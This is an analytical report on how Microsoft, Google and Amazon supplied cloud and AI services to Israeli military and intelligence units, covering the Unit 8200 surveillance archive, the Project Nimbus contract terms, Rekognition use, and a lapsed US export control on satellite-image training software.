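Khlaaf and colleagues criticised the executive order behind the Justice Department's rule for leaving out AI models. They wrote before the department finished the rule, and the final version partly addresses their criticism. One of its examples treats a licence to use a chatbot as a banned sale if the chatbot can reproduce bulk personal data from its training and the seller should know this. The rule does not restrict a model merely because its developers used personal data.

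An AI model may be more useful to an army for analysing personal data than for any it retains from training. Given a broker's file, it could match each phone's night-time address with property records and social media posts, even if none of those people appeared in its training data. Keeping the broker's file from the army would therefore prevent this, while removing personal data from the training set would do little.

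## Microsoft Azure and Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, reportedly rented storage for intercepted phone calls, and software to search them, from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Unlike an army that buys phone location records from a broker, the unit already had its data. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had misused its technology. Four months later, after a press investigation, the company cut off some of the unit's services.

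### The statement of May 2025

In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2025) published in February, an Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and voice messages. The officer searched the text for patterns, such as people giving each other directions, which the military's own AI systems could then help pinpoint on the ground. According to a later Fortune article, the Associated Press also found that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

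Some Microsoft employees had campaigned against the Israeli contracts since founding the group No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, according to The National (2026). Microsoft reviewed the relationship internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, and the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

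Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers do with its software on their own servers or what happens in Israel's government cloud, which other suppliers run. Neither limit applied to Azure, which runs on Microsoft's machines.

Microsoft also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. So the company could judge individual uses when a customer asked for special help, but ordinary Azure services needed no such approval.

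### The investigation of August 2025

On 6 August The Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, conceived the project. In 2015 he had dealt with a wave of stabbings in which many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. An officer who served under him said Sariel's response was to start "tracking everyone, all the time". But the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects.

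In November 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit, at times daily, to build it a separate area within Azure. According to the leaked documents, the unit told Microsoft it planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data there, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

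By July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters put this at the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio. They calculated that figure from the amount of storage, though some later accounts treat it as a count of recordings. The calculation assumes about 58 megabytes an hour, which is the quality of a music file. Phone networks compress speech to roughly a tenth of that, so the same space could hold far more than 200 million hours of calls. The data could also include far fewer, because other military units used Azure too and the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

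Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. In the West Bank, it often served as a basis for arrests. One officer said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the archive. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

In a reply printed by +972 Magazine, Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The company told reporters that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored, according to JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government*.

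Unit 8200 went ahead with using Azure despite a 2022 warning from Israeli Justice Ministry lawyers that courts could order cloud companies to restrict services to Israel. The lawyers noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations.

### What a cloud supplier can see

Azure customers buy services through subscriptions, which are billed separately, and Microsoft has to measure use to calculate each bill. For storage, it records how many terabytes the customer keeps, in which region, and how much data moves in and out. For transcription it counts hours of audio, and for translation it counts characters. Microsoft also has the contract, the names of the customer's administrators, their technical support requests, and its own engineers' emails and time records.

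Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, from five rights groups, cites leaked internal figures showing that the military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023. The Associated Press gives a figure of nearly 200 times, perhaps because it covers different products or months. Translation and a language model made up almost three-quarters of the use, and speech services the rest. Microsoft also provided an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support to Israeli intelligence units during the war, about ten years' work for one person.

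Microsoft can't learn from any of this who is speaking on a recording, what they say, or what an officer does after reading the transcript. The barrier is partly technical. If a customer encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the keys, the supplier can't read them. But the supplier often manages the keys and could open the files if it chose to. Transcription software also has to process the audio in readable form, even if no employee listens to it. The public accounts don't explain how Unit 8200 protected its files.

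The remaining barrier to inspecting customers' content is Microsoft's own promise not to do so. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that it does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation". The promise is worth keeping in most cases, since hospitals and newspapers also use Azure. If Microsoft opened a ministry's files because of a press report, other governments would ask it to open their critics' files.

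A supplier can still tell from usage records when it should ask questions. In an invented example, an intelligence unit has 50,000 suspects under surveillance, and each spends an hour a day on the phone, producing 1.5 million hours of audio a month. If the unit's bill shows 20 million hours of transcription a month, the recordings must come from about 670,000 people talking for an hour a day, or from more people who talk less. The supplier couldn't tell who those people were, but it would know that they weren't only the suspects.

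### The second review

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The company acknowledged that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance, so the review had to determine whether the report was true.

The reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records, which Smith's 25 September note to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, lists as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The records contained evidence supporting "elements of" The Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions of a unit in the ministry.

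Smith's note did not name the unit or the disabled services. According to a Guardian report summarised in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, Microsoft had told Israeli officials the previous week that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service by storing the surveillance data on Azure. Microsoft says it also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate.

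Covington finished its work after the September announcement. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, is a few pages long, mostly about the company's policies and plans, and contains no new factual findings. Microsoft has not published Covington's report.

### Why the first review found nothing

Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. This explains why Microsoft did not know what was on the recordings, but not what else it missed, because the reporters also had Microsoft's own documents. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a shareholder briefing by the campaign group Ekō and three investor groups, makes this point. The second review confirms it, since it also relied on Microsoft's records and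 found support for the allegations within six weeks.

The first review seems to have relied too heavily on staff in Israel. According to Arab News, its conclusion rested on their assurances, which executives in the United States later doubted. The Guardian identified several Israeli employees who managed projects with Unit 8200, and all of them had written online that they had served in the unit or were reservists in it. Many people in Israel's technology industry have served there, so this alone is weak evidence of concealment. But those employees had a personal tie to the customer, and some may have had a legal duty not to discuss its work. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but that mentions of full servers and audio files made it "pretty clear".

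The two reviews also started from different questions. Dozens of employees asked whether their product has harmed anyone will mostly say they don't know of any harm. The August report named a unit, a country, a type of file and a date, and the reviewers could check billing records and emails for each. But Microsoft had a useful lead before May, because the Associated Press had reported in February that the military was using Azure to transcribe intercepted calls. It would have been sensible to check next who was buying transcription, and how much.

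Microsoft said in May that it had found "no evidence" of harm and that the ministry had kept to its terms of service. The first finding meant very little. Microsoft's bills don't show whether an officer read a transcript and then proposed a target, so the company would probably have found no evidence whether or not this happened. Microsoft could check the second finding against its own records, and that finding turned out to be wrong.

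### Evidence for storage, surveillance and strikes

The Israeli military kept large amounts of data on Azure in Europe. Reporters saw this in leaked documents, and Microsoft confirmed the storage in the Netherlands from its own records. After the article appeared, the military's spokesperson said that Microsoft had never worked with the military on storing or processing data. This contradicts Microsoft's findings unless the spokesperson meant "worked with" very narrowly.

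There is also good, though less direct, evidence that the data included recorded calls from the general population. Several people with inside knowledge of the project described this, and Microsoft reportedly told Israel that Unit 8200 had broken the rules by storing such data. Israeli critics of the cut-off mostly defended the surveillance as a way to prevent attacks. However, nobody outside the Israeli military is known to have examined the files. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping with mass surveillance, a firmer claim than Smith's own.

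There is less evidence that officers used the archive to choose strike targets. The three intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine and the officer who spoke to the Associated Press are all anonymous, and the officer may be one of the three. No published account links the archive to a particular strike, and no leaked document about its use in strikes has appeared. Covington reported no finding on targeting.

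The claim is nevertheless credible. The sources were describing their own organisation's work, and armies have long used intercepted calls to find people. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and that its inputs reportedly include intercepted calls, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). The Associated Press also warned of mistranslations. If Azure's translation of a call feeds such a score, an error could make an innocent person look more suspicious. The Israeli military says these systems help analysts and do not replace their decisions.

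Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's central computing unit, said publicly in July 2024 that civilian cloud services had kept its systems running, including its target database, after its own computers reached their limits. Access Now quotes her as calling the military's cloud infrastructure a weapon "for all intents and purposes". Her remarks covered several suppliers and did not concern Unit 8200's archive, so they support a general link between rented computing and targeting, but not the specific claim about the calls.

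### Where the data went

Soon after the August article, Unit 8200 moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre, and sources said it might be going to Amazon Web Services, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to questions. Microsoft's final summary mentioned press reports of a planned move to a competing cloud but did not confirm the destination. Rights groups wrote that Microsoft had allegedly helped transfer the data from Europe to Israel.

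The two destinations are compatible, since Amazon has data centres in Israel. Amazon and Google hold Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, which Microsoft failed to win in 2021.

The unit had time to move the data in the 50 days between the article and Microsoft's announcement. Moving 8,000 terabytes in that time requires a steady 15 gigabits a second, and a 100-gigabit link could do it in about a week. Microsoft meters data that leaves its servers, so it could have noticed the move in its own figures while Covington was still working.

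Microsoft could have frozen the account so that the unit could not add, copy or delete anything until the review ended. That would have kept the recordings in the Netherlands, where the government had said it would ask for further investigation. But it would also have locked an intelligence service out of its archive during a war on the basis of a press report, and Israel would have blamed Microsoft for any attack that followed. Letting the unit leave with its data was easier, but it meant that the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft after the cut-off.

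Israeli accounts disagree about how much damage the cut-off did. According to Lawfare, the military gave no official response at first, but unnamed officials told Israeli media that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the cut-off did no damage. Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reported that the unit had withdrawn its data beforehand. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argued that the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence, and Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said it was liable to harm national security. The officials had reason to play down the loss, and the critics had reason to stress it. The unit may also have kept all its recordings but lost some of the software for searching them, at least until it found a replacement.

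### Shareholders, rights groups and the Israel office

Shareholders began pressing Microsoft before The Guardian's report. On 1 July 2025, 59 of them, with shares worth more than $80 million, proposed that the company report on how well it identifies customers who use its technology to violate human rights. Their stake was about 0.002 per cent of the company, then worth some $3.8 trillion. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December, according to The National.

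The briefing for the proposal describes an earlier warning from the law firm Foley Hoag, which assessed Microsoft's sales to US police and immigration agencies in 2023. Foley Hoag advised the company to consider a similar study of its military customers, whom Microsoft had asked it to leave out. It also noted that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow formal procedures for identifying human rights risks. Microsoft has never publicly confirmed that it carried out the military study.

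Six rights groups wrote to Microsoft on 26 September 2025, the day after the cut-off, and published the letter in October. They welcomed the decision but asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argued that Microsoft had long had reason to check these customers more closely, because it endorses a UN standard that sets higher expectations for companies in a conflict.

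In the second letter, sent on 7 May 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and three other groups asked Microsoft to publish the full findings and to state which services it had suspended and which Unit 8200 still had. They also asked how Microsoft would compensate Palestinians whom its services had helped to harm. The summary in June answered few of these questions, and didn't list the suspended services or mention compensation.

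In the same month as the letter, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, was "stepping down" after four years. The announcement praised the growth of the business and did not mention the ministry, but Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had come to Israel some weeks earlier to examine the sales team that dealt with the ministry. They had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took charge of the Israeli branch.

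Microsoft declined to comment to Globes, whose account relies on unnamed sources. EFF, a US digital rights group, wrote that Microsoft had fired Haimovich, but complained that outsiders had to infer the connection with the investigation. The connection is likely because the governance managers also left, and their job presumably included checking how customers used the products. In August Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run the chipmaker Nvidia's Israeli business for ten years, as the new general manager, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

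### The measures of June 2026

Microsoft listed five changes in its final summary. It is strengthening its review of national security deals before signing them, reexamining how it oversees staff with security clearances in some countries outside the United States, and periodically reviewing its rules and how it applies them. It is also giving employees more guidance and has opened a new channel for reporting concerns.

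A stricter review before signing might have caught the Unit 8200 project. In 2021 Microsoft knew the customer was an intelligence unit, and according to the leaked documents it learned that the unit wanted to move most of its data, some of it top secret, so a reviewer could have asked whose data it was. But Nadella had reportedly called the partnership "critical", and Microsoft hasn't said whether its reviewers can block a deal the chief executive wants. It may soon have to use the new process on the same customer, because Globes reported that the ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

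Periodic checks would cover what happens after a contract is signed. The Israeli military's use of AI tools grew 64-fold in the six months after September 2023, equivalent to doubling every month. If Microsoft had set an alert for a tenfold rise by any military customer at war, steady growth at that pace would have triggered it around the start of January 2024, 19 months before The Guardian's report. Microsoft has promised to re-examine what triggers extra checks, but has published no thresholds. A sharp rise would only be a reason to ask the customer about its use, since an army at war also needs more computing for payroll and medical supplies.

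The measure on security clearances comes closest to addressing the cause of the failed first review, but it is the hardest to carry out. An employee with an Israeli clearance may break Israeli law by telling headquarters what a secret project is for. Microsoft says it will keep obeying such laws, so clearer guidance can't remove that legal risk. The company could instead keep cleared staff out of jobs that check compliance, and refuse projects that nobody at headquarters is allowed to understand. The summary includes a promise of unspecified changes but neither of these steps.

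More guidance would have helped employees who did not realise that the terms ruled out mass surveillance, but it would have done little to stop managers who knew what the data probably was and wanted the business.

The reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, lets employees anonymously raise concerns about how Microsoft develops or supplies technology. It could have given the people who leaked documents to The Guardian another option, if they had trusted it. But staff had warned Microsoft, and some had been protesting for over a year. The rights groups say the company often responded to employees' calls with reprisals. In August 2025 it fired two employees after protesters occupied Smith's office, though breaking into an office is different from reporting a concern. Microsoft could build trust in the channel by publishing how many reports it receives and how many lead to contract changes.

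None of the five measures would let anyone check what a customer has stored. The Decoder makes the same criticism of the investigation. Microsoft could add an exception to its privacy promise in contracts with military and intelligence customers, allowing an independent inspector with the right clearance to look at a sample of files after a serious allegation. Unit 8200 would probably have refused such a clause and bought its storage elsewhere. According to Globes, defence units have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software.

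## Project Nimbus: a contract that limits the supplier

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its contracts let it enforce its own terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that freedom in 2021, when they signed Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract.

### What Israel bought

In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The cloud services tender was worth 4 billion shekels ($1.2 billion), according to The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. The two companies signed in May and promised to spend the equivalent of a fifth of the contract's value in Israel, according to Teitelbaum's *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs* (2021).

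Israel wanted its data kept inside the country, so both companies built data centres there. Until those opened, the government used sites in Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany.

Amazon (2021) said the contract covered ministries, municipalities, government-owned companies and other public bodies, and did not mention the armed forces. But *Nimbus Tender*, by Israel's Government Procurement Administration, names the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli military among its partners in the project. Much of the work is civilian. ITPro's *Google Cloud wins tender with Israeli judiciary* describes a deal with the rabbinical courts, which handle divorces, child custody and wills.

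The contract initially runs for seven years, but Google staff noted in an internal report that Israel could extend it to as long as 23. They also expected a data centre in Israel to attract banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva, bringing in much more income than the tender alone. Google put the total income at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

### What Google knew before it signed

In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that if Google won Project Nimbus, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract without Google's consent, and Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches, according to his email, quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

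Google staff assessed the deal in more detail the next month. They expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). They warned that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and advised the company to seek further assurances. It is unclear whether Google got any. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. But in 2022 The Intercept reported that Google's full set of AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

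Google's poor visibility into how its services were used was partly normal, since any cloud supplier sees a customer's bills but not the contents of its files. Google was more unusual in how little it could do about what it did see. It also agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company. Microsoft's first review seems to have failed partly because headquarters relied on staff in Israel, and Google agreed to a similar divide from the start.

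Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions about its visibility or control. It repeated an earlier statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies that govern it, and that "nothing has changed".

### Which terms apply

Google has said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Google's public terms forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or can cause death or serious harm. But the Israeli government wrote in an overview of the contract that only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. The finance ministry told The Intercept that these terms are confidential. In a separate document on third-party software sold through Nimbus, the government ruled out restrictions "of any kind", including rules on permitted use.

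Both accounts may be partly true, since Google's Acceptable Use Policy could apply to the contract but give way where it conflicted with the government's requirements. In a later internal report, Google staff discussed Israel's acceptance of the policy but treated it mainly as a rule against things like viruses and sexual images. They noted that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" would prevail.

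Google also says that Nimbus is not for classified or very sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence. Google's internal files describe unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security service Shin Bet, and a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified work. Google did not say whether it had any part in Natrolite. An army can do a lot of useful work on unclassified systems, and Israeli security sources told +972 Magazine that the military had used the Nimbus infrastructure extensively.

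### The ban on suspending service

Asked in 2021 whether the companies could shut down services, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies also could not refuse to serve particular government bodies.

In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published further details from leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to their investigation, republished by The Wire, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they change their policies. If they restrict it anyway, Israel can sue and collect heavy penalties. Officials had worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might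 lead the companies to cut Israel off.

According to a finance ministry analysis of the deal, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The contract therefore protects people against surveillance only as far as Israeli law does.

Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and called the report an attempt to "falsely imply" that its account of the contract had changed. Amazon said that it does not discuss customers without their consent and can't see their workloads. The finance ministry said that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and declined to reveal the terms. None of the three denied in these replies that the clause exists, and Ganz had described it in public four years earlier. The evidence for the clause is strong,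 although its exact wording and the size of the penalties remain secret.

### Payments that signal a court order

Courts and police who order a cloud company to hand over data often forbid it to tell the customer. Under the leaked terms, Google and Amazon must alert Israel anyway by sending it a small payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The sum in shekels is the country's telephone code followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so an American order (code 1) means a payment of 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (code 39) means 3,900. Each sum identifies a single code, because no country's code begins with another's, though a few countries, such as the United States and Canada, share one. If the company decides that this payment would break the gag order, it must instead pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, so Israel learns that some country has its data but not which one.

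Several former US prosecutors told The Guardian that the payments could breach a company's duty to keep an order secret. Israeli officials had written that their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies would then have to break either the law or the contract.

Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. If that is accurate, it signed a promise it has no process for keeping. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal duties "categorically wrong", and the finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law. Neither company answered when asked if it had ever made such a payment. The evidence for the signalling arrangement comes from the leaked documents and from sources familiar with the negotiations, so it is weaker than the evidence for the ban on suspension.

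### What a supplier can do about misuse

Suppose a newspaper reports that an intelligence unit is storing a whole population's phone calls on a cloud supplier's servers, and the supplier's billing records support the report. An ordinary acceptable-use term might allow the supplier to suspend the service: "The customer may not use the services to violate the legal rights of others. The supplier may suspend any service that the customer uses in breach of this rule." A no-suspension term might prevent it from doing so: "The supplier may not suspend or restrict any service to any government body, even if that body breaches the supplier's terms." Both wordings are invented, but the second follows the reported content of the Nimbus contract.

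| Step | Ordinary acceptable-use term | No-suspension term |
|---|---|---|
| Search its own bills, emails and support records | Allowed | Allowed, but cleared staff may have to withhold what they know |
| Ask the customer to explain | The customer may lose the service if it refuses | The customer can ignore the question |
| Disable one service for one unit | Allowed, usually after notice | Breach of contract, with penalties |
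| End the whole contract | Allowed if the customer doesn't stop | Breach of contract, with penalties |
| Keep a new product from this customer | Usually allowed | Probably possible only by withholding it from everyone |

Microsoft disabled particular services for one unit, the step that a no-suspension term most clearly blocks. The term also weakens milder steps such as questioning the customer, who has little reason to answer a supplier that can't act on the answers.

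A supplier bound by such a term could still argue that the surveillance breaks Israeli law, but the contract is under Israeli jurisdiction, so an Israeli court would decide. The supplier might also refuse engineering help that the contract doesn't require.

Google could also break the contract and pay for the breach. Its forecast of $3.3 billion over five years, or $660 million a year, is less than 0.2 per cent of the $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024, so it could probably afford to lose the business. A larger obstacle is that the data centres and many of the staff are in Israel, where a court could order the staff to keep the service running.

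### Google's change of principles

After its staff protested against Maven in 2018, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It later used this pledge to defend Nimbus. In May 2024 a spokesperson told The Intercept (2024) that Google would not design or deploy AI "as weapons or weapons systems, or for mass surveillance".

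Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. The revised principles still promise human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, as EFF points out. But a promise of due diligence leaves the company to judge each sale, and employees no longer have a definite ban on weapons work to hold it to.

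The change probably made little practical difference to Nimbus, because Israel had secured its right to the services whatever policies Google adopted later. But it weakened the company's defence of the contract. A few months later, Alphabet's board recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of military and surveillance customers, and cited the AI principles as one reason the audit was unnecessary.

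*גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026) reports that a group of DeepMind employees resigned in October 2026 over sales of AI for military use, and that others were preparing to leave. They said that Google did not supervise the use of its systems well enough, and that colleagues kept quiet for fear of harming their careers. In 2018, staff pressure led Google to let a contract lapse. Nimbus gives Google far less room to do the same, and Israel negotiated the contract with such pressure in mind.

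### Photographs on Amazon's servers

In November 2026, The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that an Israeli military department had sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the Gaza war and planned to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to recognise faces. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, soldiers had routinely photographed people at checkpoints, including people displaced by Israeli airstrikes. The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages as well as suspected militants.

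Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists agree. The user chooses the score that counts as a match. Even at a strict setting that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search for one man among 3.5 million photographs will return three or four strangers on average, whether or not he is in the collection. Poor pictures make errors more common. The New York Times had earlier reported that commercial face recognition sometimes led the Israeli military to mistake civilians for militants.

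In *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, Truzman (2026) complained on behalf of HonestReporting, a group that monitors coverage of Israel, that the newspaper never told readers what the tool can and can't do. The complaint is reasonable, but a full explanation would include the false matches. The Jerusalem Post's account links the photographs to identifying people, but not to a particular strike.

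AWS said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. But the department had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload, so some employees may have known about it without opening any files. AWS also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. The Israeli military declined to comment.

In June 2020 Amazon stopped American police from using Rekognition to compare faces, and it extended that ban indefinitely in May 2021, days before the Nimbus signing. If the photographs fell under Nimbus and the leaked terms are accurate, Amazon could not impose the same ban on the Israeli military without breaching the contract.

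EFF wrote in 2026 that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, while Google had repeatedly promised an answer and never sent one. EFF wants both companies to publish an independent assessment and to commit to suspending services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm. The companies could publish an assessment if they settled the confidentiality terms, but the contract, as reported, rules out such a suspension.

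### Continuity and due diligence

Israel has a serious argument for the clause, because a state that moves its courts, tax records and military systems to a foreign company's cloud could lose them all to a boycott campaign or a ruling in another country. Microsoft's decision to cut off an intelligence unit during a war showed that the risk was real. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about relying on foreign AI companies and urged the country to develop its own data centres. Any government might want similar guarantees, since an unelected company could otherwise shut down a ministry's systems.

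León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's admission that it could not monitor the use of its services "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". The ban on suspending service is a second obstacle, because a company bound by it can do little more than complain even if it discovers serious abuse.

The argument for continuity justifies a narrower clause than the one Israel reportedly obtained. A contract could guarantee uninterrupted service to courts and hospitals but let the supplier, after an independent review and 90 days' notice, withdraw face recognition or bulk transcription from a military unit. Unit 8200 moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in less than 50 days, so 90 days would probably be enough to move an archive, though replacing the software might take longer. The notice period would also let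 the customer continue the misuse with another supplier, as Unit 8200 may have done.

Israel might have rejected such a clause. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. Google's best chance to limit the military's use of its AI was therefore before it bid, when its consultant advised it to withhold those tools. Google might have lost the contract if it had followed that advice.

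## The US export control on image-analysis software, and the cloud

Google and Amazon have reportedly given up the power to withdraw their services from the Israeli military, regardless of their own policies. A government can still forbid a sale by refusing an export licence. The United States has written only one export control for software that finds objects in satellite images, which took effect in January 2020 and lapsed three years later.

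### How the regulations decide whether a sale needs a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology. They apply to items in the United States, to American-made items abroad, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations, but a company that decides its sale needs no licence can ship without asking BIS.

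To decide whether it needs a licence, the company first classifies the item. BIS keeps a control list that describes items by their technical features and gives each entry a five-character number. Each entry states why the United States controls the item, such as for national security or regional stability, and a chart shows which destinations need a licence for that reason. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for an exception. An item that matches no entry is EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

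The buyer or the purpose can change that answer. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes, and for most of them even an EAR99 item needs a licence. Other rules require a licence when an item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or be used for certain missiles or by certain armed forces.

The rules on how a product will be used depend on what the seller knows. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. BIS guidance lists warning signs, such as a buyer who won't say what the product is for, or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business. A seller who notices a warning sign has to look into it, but otherwise can accept what the customer says, with no general duty under the guidance to check it.

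Export controls are poorly suited to satellite images. The regulations treat information as technology when someone needs it to develop, produce or use an item, and a photograph of an airfield doesn't show how to make or operate anything. The US government instead limits images through satellite operators' licences and, for Chinese sellers, through sanctions. The Justice Department's rule covers phone location records. Export controls matter more for the software that detects objects in images.

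### The class for training software

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created class 0D521 on 6 January 2020. The class covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse satellite or aerial images. To fall into the class, a program had to do all four of these things:

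1. It let the user pick out objects on screen, such as vehicles or houses, to collect samples with the object (positive) and without it (negative).
2. It made the positive samples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on the positive and negative samples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in images, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of objects in the image.

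To build a detector for the truck-mounted launcher, an analyst would mark launchers and ordinary lorries in old images. The software might then resize every launcher to the same length, even out differences in haze, and rotate each one to point up the screen. After training, it would search new images for launchers.

The second feature made the class narrow. A truck seen from above can face any direction, so developers can turn every example the same way before training, as the rule describes. Or they can use data augmentation, which means training the network on many copies that software has randomly turned, resized and recoloured, so that it learns to recognise the truck however it appears. Popular detector packages such as YOLO have this built in. Augmentation adds the variation that the second feature was supposed to remove, so much of the ordinary training software of 2020 probably fell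 outside the class from the start. The description is so specific that officials may have had one product in mind, although the notice names none.

The class also left out finished detectors. An army that wants to find launchers needs the trained weights and a small program to run them. These can't train a network and have no graphical interface for collecting samples, so they lack two of the four features. Read literally, the rule let an American firm train a launcher detector in the United States and export it as EAR99.

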